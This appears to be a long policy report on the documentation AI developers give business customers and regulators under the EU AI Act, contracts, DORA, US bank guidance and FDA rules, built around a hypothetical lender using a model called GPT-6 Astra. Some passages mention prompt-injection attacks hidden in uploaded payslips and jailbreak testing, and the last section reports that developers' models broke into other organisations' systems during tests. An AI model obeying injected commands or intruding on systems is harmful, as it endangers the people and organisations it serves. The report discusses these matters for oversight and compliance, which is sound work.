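President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order targets laws that the administration thinks impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It does not itself repeal any state law. The Federal Communications Commission also opened an inquiry into overriding state AI rules, which California opposed, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

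Congress could override the state laws directly, and members of both chambers have drafted bills that would. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, which says states could not enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

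Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so either draft, if enacted, could end some or all of California's publication duties. How much the public then learned would depend on what the federal law required developers to publish and what they chose to keep publishing.

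## What do business customers receive beyond the public card?

In the EU, a company that builds another developer's model into its own system has a legal right to information about that model. The standard information doesn't include test results, so the company has to ask for those separately. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer business customers confidential documents, but these are mostly about the developer's information security. A customer will usually find more evidence of how a model behaves in the public system card.

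### The legal right to information

The right comes from Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that a developer must provide:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
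- the software, tools and instructions needed to build the model into a system;
- the type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated it.

The European Commission's published text of Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A developer could supply every item in Annex XII and still fail to meet this requirement, because none of the items covers how often the model makes mistakes or how often attacks on it succeed.

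Banks that only deploy a finished product don't have a right to this information. Neither do banks that build on a small open model, because the exemption for free and open-source licences covers the information meant for customers as well as the technical file.

It is less clear whether a bank can demand information that it needs only for its banking supervisor. Article 53 and the European Commission's *General FAQ* refer to duties under the AI Act. *Recital 101* is broader and mentions obligations "under this or other regulations". But recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create duties, so the bank's claim would be weaker than one based on the AI Act. The amendments of July 2026 also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which leaves a bank with fewer current duties to cite.

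The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for exercising the right. Measure 1.2, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, requires signatories to publish contact details for customers' requests and provide the standard information. Signatories must also answer requests for further information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model's relevant abilities and limits or to comply with the AI Act. They must answer within 14 days of the request, unless circumstances are exceptional.

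### What the Model Documentation Form gives each recipient

The *Model Documentation Form* lists the standard information. Signatories can fill it in or write their own document covering the same items. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers should give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request, while the AI Office and national authorities have to ask for theirs.

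| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Length of training | Days, and days of chip use | A range | Nothing |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
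| Design of the model and its training, with reasons | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Type of data, broad origin and curation | Description | Description | Description |
| How the developer obtained the data and looked for bias | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Figure | Figure | Nothing |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |
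| Results of evaluations or adversarial tests | No such item | No such item | No such item |

The range for parameters can be very wide. The model with 200 billion parameters in the earlier example would go in the band from 100 billion to 500 billion, and the top band is simply "more than 1 trillion". Even a customer who somehow knew that the developer had used 10 trillion tokens of training text could only place the computation between

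6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24

and

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25,

which is on both sides of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Customers therefore can't use the form to check whether a developer has classified its model correctly.

The range also seems to fall short of the law, because Annex XII requires the "number of parameters". A developer could reply that the exact number is a trade secret, which Article 53 allows it to protect. But it could not cite the form as proof of compliance, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence. The exact number matters little to most buyers anyway, and a bank choosing a model for loan work has much more use for an error rate.

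The form is also short. It recommends lengths for seven of the descriptions that customers receive, from 20 words on the architecture to 300 on data curation, for a total of 1,120 words. The system cards of September 2026 are hundreds of pages long. A customer who has read the card for a leading model may learn little from the form beyond the range of parameters, some technical requirements and a paragraph or two on how the developer prepared its data.

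If a small developer publishes no card, the form may be the only written description its customers get. Customers should note the date and version number at the top, because signatories have to update the form when the facts change. Signatories must also keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, so a bank can later ask for the version that applied when it made a particular decision.

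### Asking for test results

The form's item most closely related to testing covers extra materials that the developer makes available, such as evaluation code. A customer could use the code to run some of the developer's tests, but a developer that shares no such materials can leave the item empty. The AI Office receives test results for models with systemic risk through the confidential Model Report, which customers have no right to see.

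A customer who wants results has to request them under the second part of Measure 1.2 and explain why it needs them. Suppose a European bank is building its loan tool on GPT-6 Astra. The bank could ask which safeguards were running in Gray Swan's prompt injection test, whether the version it would buy has the same ones, and whether any attacks came in documents like the pay slips that applicants upload. It would need the answers to decide what its own filters must catch. If OpenAI received the request on 1 December, its reply would be due by 15 December.

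OpenAI could give all of those answers without revealing the wording of an attack. It could much more easily refuse a request for "all red-teaming results", because the Code covers only necessary information and the full results could contain working jailbreaks. Customers therefore do better to start from the public card and ask about specific gaps in it, such as those in the earlier checklist for adversarial tests.

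The Code doesn't explain what happens when information is both necessary to the customer and a trade secret. The developer might offer it under a confidentiality agreement, provide a summary, or refuse. A customer who thinks the refusal breaks the law can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The complaint must show that the company is a downstream provider and give enough detail for officials to assess the alleged breach. The Commission handles complaints in confidence but doesn't accept anonymous ones through this channel. Its instructions set no deadline for a decision, so a bank can't count on an answer before its next examination.

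### What developers make available in practice

OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, links to the company's public system cards, safety frameworks and summaries of training content. Customers who want the model documentation have to request it through an online form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. OpenAI promises to "acknowledge and review" requests, but the help page doesn't mention the 14-day limit.

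Google's similar page, *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, asks visitors to identify themselves as the AI Office, a national authority or a downstream provider. Both companies' pages require customers to request information, although under the Code's form, developers should proactively give downstream providers the information intended for them. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed the whole Code, so they owe customers the same contact point, information and deadline.

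Business customers everywhere can also use the developers' trust portals, websites where a company keeps its security certificates and audit reports. The main document there is usually the SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over several months, while a Type I report covers only their design on one date.

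| Document | Who can get it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | The model's behaviour, abilities and safeguards |
| OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate | Anyone | How the company manages information security |
| OpenAI's SOC 2 Type II report | Customers with a portal account | Controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy |
| Summary of OpenAI's penetration tests | Customers, on request | Attempts to break into the service, and whether OpenAI has fixed the faults |
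| Anthropic's SOC 2 reports | Customers, on request | The company's controls |
| Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate | Through its trust centre | How the company manages its AI work |

The latest SOC 2 report in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* runs from July 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI does not list the SOC 2 standard's fifth category, processing integrity, among those in the report. That category concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but even if the report included it, a bank could not learn from it how often a model invents a fact about a loan applicant.

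OpenAI promised in its November 2024 security terms that penetration tests would take place at least once a year, and that customers could get summary details on request. Penetration testers look for weaknesses in the computers and software that run the service. They might try to steal another customer's files from a server, but they would not test how the model responds to attacks, which is a red-teamer's job.

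Of the certificates in the table, only ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, comes close to covering model behaviour. Anthropic lists it among its credentials, along with ISO 27001 and SOC 2. According to Anthropic's announcement of the certification, the certificate and an overview of the standard are in its trust centre. A certified company has procedures for assessing and controlling the risks of its AI. The certificate doesn't contain results for any model, so two models from the same company could behave very differently under the same certificate.

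A supervisor can still find some answers in these documents, such as how a developer vets the subcontractors that handle client data. In its security terms, OpenAI commits to assessing the security of every outside supplier and to having written contracts that require safeguards for customer data. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, a customer can also object to a new sub-processor, meaning a subcontractor that handles personal data. If the customer and OpenAI can't resolve the objection within 30 days, either may end the affected services, and the customer gets back any prepaid fees for the remaining period. The bank therefore has some control over who handles its data, but its strongest option is to stop using the service.

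### The clauses that decide whether a document is useful

Whether a bank can show its supervisor a document it holds depends on the contract, usually called an enterprise agreement. The comparison below uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms. It draws on different versions because neither company's current terms cover every point.

OpenAI's column describes its *Services Agreement* from May 2025. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the text, shows that the right to leave within five business days remained in August 2026. Anthropic's current terms date from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

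| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see confidential information | Affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it | Employees, agents and advisers who need it (version for US government buyers) |
| Care that the recipient must take | Reasonable measures | The same care as for its own information, and at least reasonable care |
| Disclosure required by law | Allowed, with reasonable efforts to notify the other side first | Allowed, with prompt notice and full cooperation (2024 versions) |
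| Notice of changes | Email if an update materially reduces what the service can do | Email about changes to the main terms and policies |
| Suspension of the service | If the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules, or there is a security emergency | Grounds include a supplier cutting off something the service needs; no liability for the consequences |

**Disclosure to a regulator.** Neither list of permitted readers includes regulators, so the bank must rely on the exception for disclosures required by law. That exception works well when a supervisor uses a formal power to demand a document. It is less certain to apply when an examiner informally asks to see anything the bank has on the model's security. The bank may feel it has no choice, but the developer could argue that no law required the disclosure.

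The wording of the exception also varies between contracts. In Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers who bought its models through Google's cloud, the exception covers anything required by "law, or court or administrative order", which should include a supervisor's formal order. But those terms also required the customer to "fully cooperate" with Anthropic (Anthropic, 2024), as did an older version of its standard terms. If Anthropic wanted to keep a document from the supervisor, the bank could owe cooperation to both. OpenAI's agreement requires only reasonable efforts to give notice, where the law permits it.

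The AI Act adds its own duty of confidentiality. According to the introduction to the Code's transparency chapter, anyone who receives information from the documentation form, including customers, must respect its confidentiality. A clause naming the bank's supervisors and external auditors as permitted readers would remove most of the doubt about whether the bank may share the information with them. It would be a small concession for the developer, since supervisors usually have their own confidentiality duties.

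A bank can share its own test results more freely. OpenAI's agreement doesn't count anything the customer developed independently as confidential information, so the bank could hand over a report on how its loan tool performed on the bank's own test cases. This exclusion might not apply if the bank had used OpenAI's confidential documents to design the tests.

**Audits and testing.** The OpenAI agreement entitles a customer to the latest audit reports once a year on written request, but that clause doesn't let the customer send in its own auditors. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits, but those audits concern how the company handles the data. An auditor checking that OpenAI deletes client files on time would have no reason to look at its jailbreak test results.

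The agreement may even restrict customers' own adversarial tests. It forbids them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", with no stated exception for testing. Read literally, this bars a bank from trying to jailbreak its own loan tool before giving it to staff. OpenAI might never object, but the bank should get written permission first, because a customer who breaks this rule loses the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses.

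OpenAI has to warn customers about an update only if it "materially reduces the Services functionality". A new version might not meet that test if it writes better code but is harder to monitor, as Astra was compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, or if it refuses fewer harmful requests. A bank's evidence on the old model could therefore become outdated without the bank receiving a notice under this clause.

The bank may also have to decide whether to leave before it sees new test results. If it received a notice on Monday 2 November 2026, it would have until 9 November to give 30 days' notice that it was leaving. If it asked OpenAI for new test results under the Code on 2 November, the reply might not arrive until 16 November, a week after that deadline.

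Anthropic emails customers about changes to documents such as its commercial terms, usage policy and data-processing terms, according to the list on its legal page. That list does not include new model versions. Customers of either company who need warning of changes in a model's behaviour should ask for a contract clause that names the events that matter to them, such as the retirement of a version or a material change in its safeguards.

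**Help with compliance.** OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for judging whether the model's answers are accurate and suitable for the customer's purpose. OpenAI's help page on the AI Act also tells customers that they must assess and meet their own legal duties. Neither document includes a promise to help a bank answer its supervisor. US hospitals need an extra contract before they can use OpenAI's services with protected health information, and some services are unsuitable for such data altogether.

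OpenAI warrants that its services will match their "Documentation" in all material respects and otherwise provides them "as is". A buyer who relies on a figure in a system card should check whether the contract's definition of documentation includes the card, because otherwise the buyer may have no warranty claim if the figure is wrong.

Even a successful claim is normally capped at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A bank that paid $2 million and then lost $30 million through a security failure at OpenAI could recover at most $2 million, unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct or another exception applied. The cap protects both sides, but it doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses from third-party claims. OpenAI indemnifies the customer against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, and the customer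 indemnifies OpenAI against claims related to the applications the customer builds. If rejected applicants sued OpenAI over the bank's loan tool, the bank would have to defend OpenAI and pay whatever OpenAI owed them, with no upper limit.

ConductAtlas quotes a clause in Anthropic's terms that excludes liability for "any other consequences" of a suspension. The contract won't compensate a bank for a suspension, so a bank that depends on the model for daily work needs a fallback.

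### Buying through a cloud seller

Many companies buy models through a cloud platform they already use, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex, but the purchase can still create a contract with the developer. Under the Bedrock terms of September 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), customers contracted with Anthropic, or with its Irish company if they were in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. A bank buying this way had to read the developer's terms as well as its cloud contract, and could find different rules on confidentiality or liability in each.

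A company that buys through a cloud platform keeps its rights under the AI Act, because Article 53 doesn't require downstream providers to have bought directly from the developer. A European bank that builds on Claude through Bedrock should therefore send its questions about the model to Anthropic. Questions about the servers and access records may need to go to Amazon, and an audit report on Anthropic's systems may not cover Amazon's. The bank has to find out which company is responsible for what, preferably before an examiner asks.

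The terms can also depend on the model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to designate some models as "Covered Models" with additional conditions, so a customer who switches Claude models on the same platform can't assume that the old terms still apply in full.

Documents that reach a customer through another company may come with stricter rules. Salesforce, which sells business software, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* for its own customers. Anyone who opens it agrees to OpenAI's conditions on behalf of their employer. The reader may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services and may share it only with colleagues who need it for that purpose and have signed confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's direct agreement also allows sharing with outside contractors, but these conditions do not. The reader needs OpenAI's written consent to disclose the report to a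 third party, unless the law compels disclosure. In that case, the reader must notify OpenAI and, if OpenAI wishes to contest the demand, help it do so at OpenAI's expense. The report on Salesforce's page covers the first half of 2025, whereas OpenAI's own portal has one that runs to June 2026. A bank that can use both should choose the portal's report, which is newer and has looser terms.

OpenAI's agreement lets customers pay either the company or a reseller, but it caps liability at what the customer "paid to OpenAI". Read literally, that wording might set the cap at zero for a bank that had paid only a reseller. A court or arbitrator might well reject that reading, but a few extra words in the contract would settle the question.

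### Negotiated contracts

Most contracts between AI developers and large customers are secret, so published terms are only partial evidence of what those customers receive. A large bank may have negotiated the right to see test results, talk to the developer's safety staff or share documents with its banking supervisor. OpenAI's standard agreement forbids either side from making public statements about it without the other's written permission, which makes such concessions hard to discover. The Consumer Bankers Association's complaint about missing vendor documents suggests that such concessions are not routine, but it doesn't show what individual banks have obtained.

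Terms for US government buyers show some of what a powerful customer can change. In a version published by the reseller Carahsoft, OpenAI agreed that material updates to its policies would not bind the customer unless the customer agreed in writing or the law required the updates. However, the customer could give that agreement simply by using a new service. Anthropic's government terms make no comparable change to the list of people who may see confidential documents. They allow employees, agents and advisers with a need to know, and a bank that wanted its supervisor on the list would have to negotiate for it.

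## How does a regulated company account for a model it did not build?

A company that builds a regulated product on another developer's model has to justify the whole product to its supervisor, even though the developer holds much of the evidence about the model. It makes practical sense for a lender, for example, to have this responsibility, because only the lender knows which applicants and documents its tool will handle, and a developer with thousands of business customers can't test its model for each of them. But the lender didn't choose the training data, can't see the developer's full test results, and may not notice that the model has changed until its own results shift.

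Suppose the European lender from the earlier examples builds its credit-assessment tool on GPT-6 Astra. Astra reads the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload, proposes a risk grade and writes a short explanation. A loan officer makes the decision. The lender has negotiated no extra documentation, so it has only OpenAI's public system card, the standard information promised to downstream providers under the Code of Practice, and OpenAI's security audit report.

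### The lender's file under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI tools that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. It treats a lender that develops such a tool and puts it into service under its own name as the tool's provider, with the same duties as a company that sells such tools. The lender must write the technical file that Annex IV prescribes and assess its own compliance, and no outside body checks the file first. The lender's financial supervisor is normally the authority that may later ask for the file.

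The table lists eight questions from Annex IV and the lender's best source for each answer. "Nobody" means that no one is required to give the lender the answer, although OpenAI knows it and the AI Office can request it.

| Question from Annex IV | Best source | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| What are the system's limits and foreseeable failures? | Public card | Failures specific to lending, such as misreading a payslip |
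| Which software versions does it use, and what do updates require? | Documents under contract | Warning of updates that change the model's behaviour but remove no functions |
| What data trained it, and how did the developer select them? | Documents under contract | How OpenAI obtained the data and looked for bias |
| What cybersecurity measures protect it? | Documents under contract | How well Astra resists commands hidden in a payslip |
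| How accurate is it, overall and for particular groups? | The lender's own tests | Reliable figures for small groups |
| What human oversight does it need, and how can staff interpret its outputs? | The lender's own tests | Proof that Astra's explanation gives its real reasons |
| What were the main design choices, and why? | The lender for its tool; nobody for Astra | OpenAI's choices and reasons |
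| How much computation did development and training take? | The lender for its tool; nobody for Astra | OpenAI's figure |

Of the two gaps at the bottom, the one about design choices is more serious. Knowing the amount of computation would barely help the lender judge whether Astra can read a payslip. If OpenAI's training had rewarded confident answers to illegible documents, for example, the lender would want to know, although it could also discover this behavior by testing the model with such documents.

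It is also unclear how much of Astra's history belongs in the lender's file. Annex IV calls for an account of how the provider used, integrated or modified third parties' pre-trained systems, and for descriptions of training data only "where relevant". That wording suggests the lender can describe its use of Astra without reconstructing how OpenAI built it. If the computation figure is missing, a supervisor might therefore accept as an explanation that the developer withheld it. The lender could hardly give the same excuse for a missing error rate, because it can measure one itself.

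Article 25 is supposed to close some of these gaps. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This goes further than Article 53, which covers only information. But Article 25 lists no documents and sets no deadline, so the two sides have to decide what is necessary. OpenAI's published agreement doesn't include such help, so the lender would need extra terms.

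The company has some time to negotiate terms with the model's developer. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules apply.

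A tool already in service on the start date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing Astra with a newer model might be such a change. A lender that launches in 2027 and upgrades in 2028 could have to document development work it did years before, so it should keep records from the beginning.

Applicants may be able to demand an explanation sooner. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In a February 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The rule may still cover our lender, even though it has a loan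 officer, if the officer simply follows Astra's grade. The lender can't give an authority or court information that OpenAI never gave it.

### Technology suppliers under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It governs their use of technology suppliers, which would include a developer that provides a model as an online service. The lender stays fully responsible for meeting its legal duties whatever it buys, and must keep a register of its contracts with these suppliers.

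DORA also gives the lender some leverage in negotiations. Every such contract must oblige the supplier to cooperate fully with the lender's supervisor, which largely settles whether the lender can show officials documents covered by an ordinary confidentiality clause. Stricter terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", which credit assessment probably is for a lender. The contract must then give the lender and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier, require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its service, and provide for a transition period if the lender leaves. OpenAI's published agreement contains no general right of this kind, so the lender couldn't rely on it alone.

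However, DORA is mainly about keeping services secure and running, so the audit right would cover OpenAI's ability to restore its service after an outage but is much less certain to cover test results for the model itself.

### What US bank supervisors changed in 2026

For 15 years US banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks were expected to require vendors to supply test results and evidence about a model's development, and to plan for the loss of a vendor's model. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

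In the new section on vendors, the regulators acknowledge that banks "may not receive from the vendor the underlying code, data, or methodology". They still regard it as sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, but they don't explain how a bank can understand data that the vendor keeps secret. The guidance no longer tells banks to require test results from vendors, so a bank can't cite that instruction when a vendor is reluctant to provide them.

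The guidance isn't enforceable, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance would not cover Astra if a US bank used the same tool. But suppose the bank had Astra extract only the applicant's income and debts, and entered those figures into a conventional statistical scorecard. The scorecard would be a model under the guidance, and input quality is one of the factors that determine a model's risk. The bank would therefore have to consider Astra's errors as a source of bad data.

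The regulators also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). KPMG reported that the regulators planned to ask for public comments on AI models, including generative ones. The OCC's November examination framework doesn't settle which vendor documents are enough either. A bank that uses a language model therefore has more freedom than before but is less certain that an examiner will accept its evidence.

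### The FDA's confidential route

US medical device rules already have a way for a supplier to give a regulator information that its own customer never sees. The FDA's *Device Master Files* explains how it works at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

1. The supplier files its confidential information directly with the FDA.
2. It gives the device maker a letter authorising the agency to consult the file.
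3. The maker includes the letter in its own application.
4. FDA reviewers read the supplier's file together with the application.

The system was designed for things like materials, packaging and sterilisation. In August 2026 the FDA asked whether the system could also work for AI models, in a discussion paper described on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A hospital device built on Astra, for example, could refer to a file from OpenAI.

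According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for patient subgroups, safeguards, and commitments about updates. Several of these items are missing from the standard information that European customers receive. One file could also support many devices, so the developer would not have to answer the same questions for each device maker.

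The maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective, because a master file isn't an approval of the model for any medical use. It would also bear some of the risk of a file it cannot read, since the FDA warns that an incomplete or inaccurate master file can harm the application that relies on it. But the supplier can't withdraw its authorisation once the FDA has used the file and approved the application, and the agency tells suppliers to notify their customers before changing a product.

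The main weakness is that developers don't have to take part. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency's acknowledgement that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, thinks some might take part to attract medical customers. That seems plausible for a developer competing for hospital business, but a device maker with a small contract would have little influence over a company the size of OpenAI.

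None of this is policy yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal guidance could be months or years away. But Innolitics reports that FDA officials suggested using the existing master file system for one of its clients' projects in 2024, so a willing developer may not have to wait for guidance.

Our European lender's model provider sends its Model Report to the AI Office, but the lender can't cite it in an Annex IV file the way a device maker cites a master file. The nearest equivalent is Article 75 of the AI Act. If a supervisor investigating a high-risk system can't get information about the underlying model despite appropriate efforts, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This could fill both "nobody" gaps in the table, but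 only for the supervisor and only after an investigation has begun.

Hospitals worry instead that doctors will be held responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible because the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Their comments were among more than 500 the agency received, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Their argument is strong for faults that a hospital could not find with reasonable effort, but weaker when a tool works as described and staff use it on patients it was not meant for. And if the company selling the device built it on someone else's model, that company would be held responsible while lacking the same evidence as the lender.

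### Model cards in federal purchasing

The US government has started to use its buying power to obtain model documentation. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum of 11 December 2025 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies to request four things when they buy a large language model:

- the acceptable use policy;
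- model, system or data cards;
- guides and other resources for users;
- a way to report outputs that break the government's principles.

A vendor with a good public model card may therefore already have most of the required minimum. The principles concern truthfulness and political neutrality, so a vendor could satisfy an agency without disclosing anything about weapons tests or jailbreaks.

Agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, including the methods and results of bias tests, the system prompts, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. But OMB advises them to avoid requiring sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. It also warns that resellers may have less information than developers, and that what an agency can get through a reseller depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The memorandum expires after two years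 unless OMB extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a purchasing instruction of 8 May, contains a standard clause that is a useful model for private contracts. On request, the contractor must describe the adversarial testing it did before deployment. It must also give advance written notice of material changes to the architecture, training data, safety policies or moderation settings that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the outputs. The department can withhold payment if the contractor fails to correct a breach.

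This notice clause would fill the gap in the second row of the lender's table. It would cover a change to training or safeguards that was likely to make Astra worse at reading payslips, even if the service lost no functions.

The clause still has exceptions that a buyer should read closely. The contractor has to disclose changes in training data only "to the extent known and disclosable", and describe the data only "where reasonably knowable". A reseller that asked OpenAI and got no answer could argue that it had complied. The clause also has to appear in subcontracts at every level, which may help, but not much if the developer refuses to sign.

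As well as documents, the department requires tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before a system goes into operation, and further checks afterwards. Systems that deal with access to credit can count as "high-impact" under the instruction, so a tool like the lender's would also need approval from legal and technical officials before the department awarded the contract.

### What companies can do without the developer's evidence

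The lender can replace some missing documents with its own tests. US bank regulators accept that comparing a model with other models may be more practical than examining its theory, and they allow the bank's own staff or outsiders to validate a vendor's product. The FDA's discussion paper lists another useful method, shadow deployment. The lender could run Astra on real applications for several weeks without showing loan officers the results, then compare Astra's grades with the officers' decisions.

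Testing for unfair treatment takes more data than many companies have. Suppose the tool wrongly gives a poor grade to 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 12% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)^2 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.02)^2 ≈ 3,800

creditworthy applicants in each group. If the second rate were 20%, about 200 in each group would be enough. A small lender might therefore find a gross disparity quickly and miss a modest one for years. It also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so its records say little about some of the applicants who matter most.

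The lender can also test pairs of applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. It may need far fewer cases this way, because the two applications in each pair are compared with each other. The Department of Energy's clause mentions a similar "prompt-pair" method for finding political and demographic bias. But the method finds only the kinds of unfairness that the lender thinks to test. It wouldn't reveal, for example, whether Astra misreads a payslip format common among one group of workers.

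The lender can also give the model less to do. When a US bank has to use a model before validating it, the regulators suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device that gives a language model a narrow role. Innolitics describes it as conversational on the outside with a fixed protocol on the inside. The lender could similarly let Astra extract figures and leave the grade to a conventional scorecard. Staff could then check the figures against the payslip and explain the grade from the scorecard's rules. But the lender would lose any other useful information Astra might have found, such as an explanation for a gap in employment.

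Monitoring matters because the developer can change the model. In an October 2024 submission to the FDA, Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes by a cloud supplier. The 2026 discussion paper includes a question for the industry about how device makers should detect and respond to such updates. The lender could start with a test set of a few hundred payslips with known answers. It should keep the set private, since a published test could end up in a later model's training data.

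Nightly tests can detect a change but can't show whether the grades predict repayment. That requires comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, which the regulators call outcomes analysis. A borrower may take a year or more to default, far longer than the gap between OpenAI's recent releases. Unless the lender can keep using the same version, it will be judging a model it has already replaced. A contract that guarantees access to a version for a fixed period would help, though the lender would miss the improvements in newer versions.

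Regulators disagree, at least in practice, about how far monitoring after launch can make up for weak evidence before it. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports the idea, which would make approval cheaper for its clients. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that existing FDA guidance already allows a similar trade for other devices but that officials have been reluctant to make it. The trade is easier to defend when the company can reverse an error, as a lender can by reconsidering a rejected application a week later, than when an error such as a wrong dose may harm a patient permanently.

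The last substitute is a fallback for when the model becomes unavailable or fails a test. DORA requires an exit strategy for services that support critical functions. A second language model could take over quickly, but the lender would have to test it just as thoroughly, and it might run on the same cloud platform and fail at the same time. Returning to loan officers with a conventional scorecard is slower but easier to justify to a supervisor. This option works only if the lender keeps enough trained staff, which is hard to do if it bought the tool to reduce their number.

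All these substitutes cost money, and large organisations can afford them more easily. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) told the FDA that existing device rules don't fully account for bias, invented answers and declining performance. It also warned that smaller, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Small lenders are also at a disadvantage. One that receives 2,000 loan applications a year would need almost four years to collect 7,600 cases for the group comparison above, even if every applicant were creditworthy and the two groups were equal in size.

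## What happened when regulators asked for more than was public?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce developers' duties. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, after both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The public has learned more about these questions than about the models, because Article 78 protects the confidential parts of any answers.

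### The AI Office's powers

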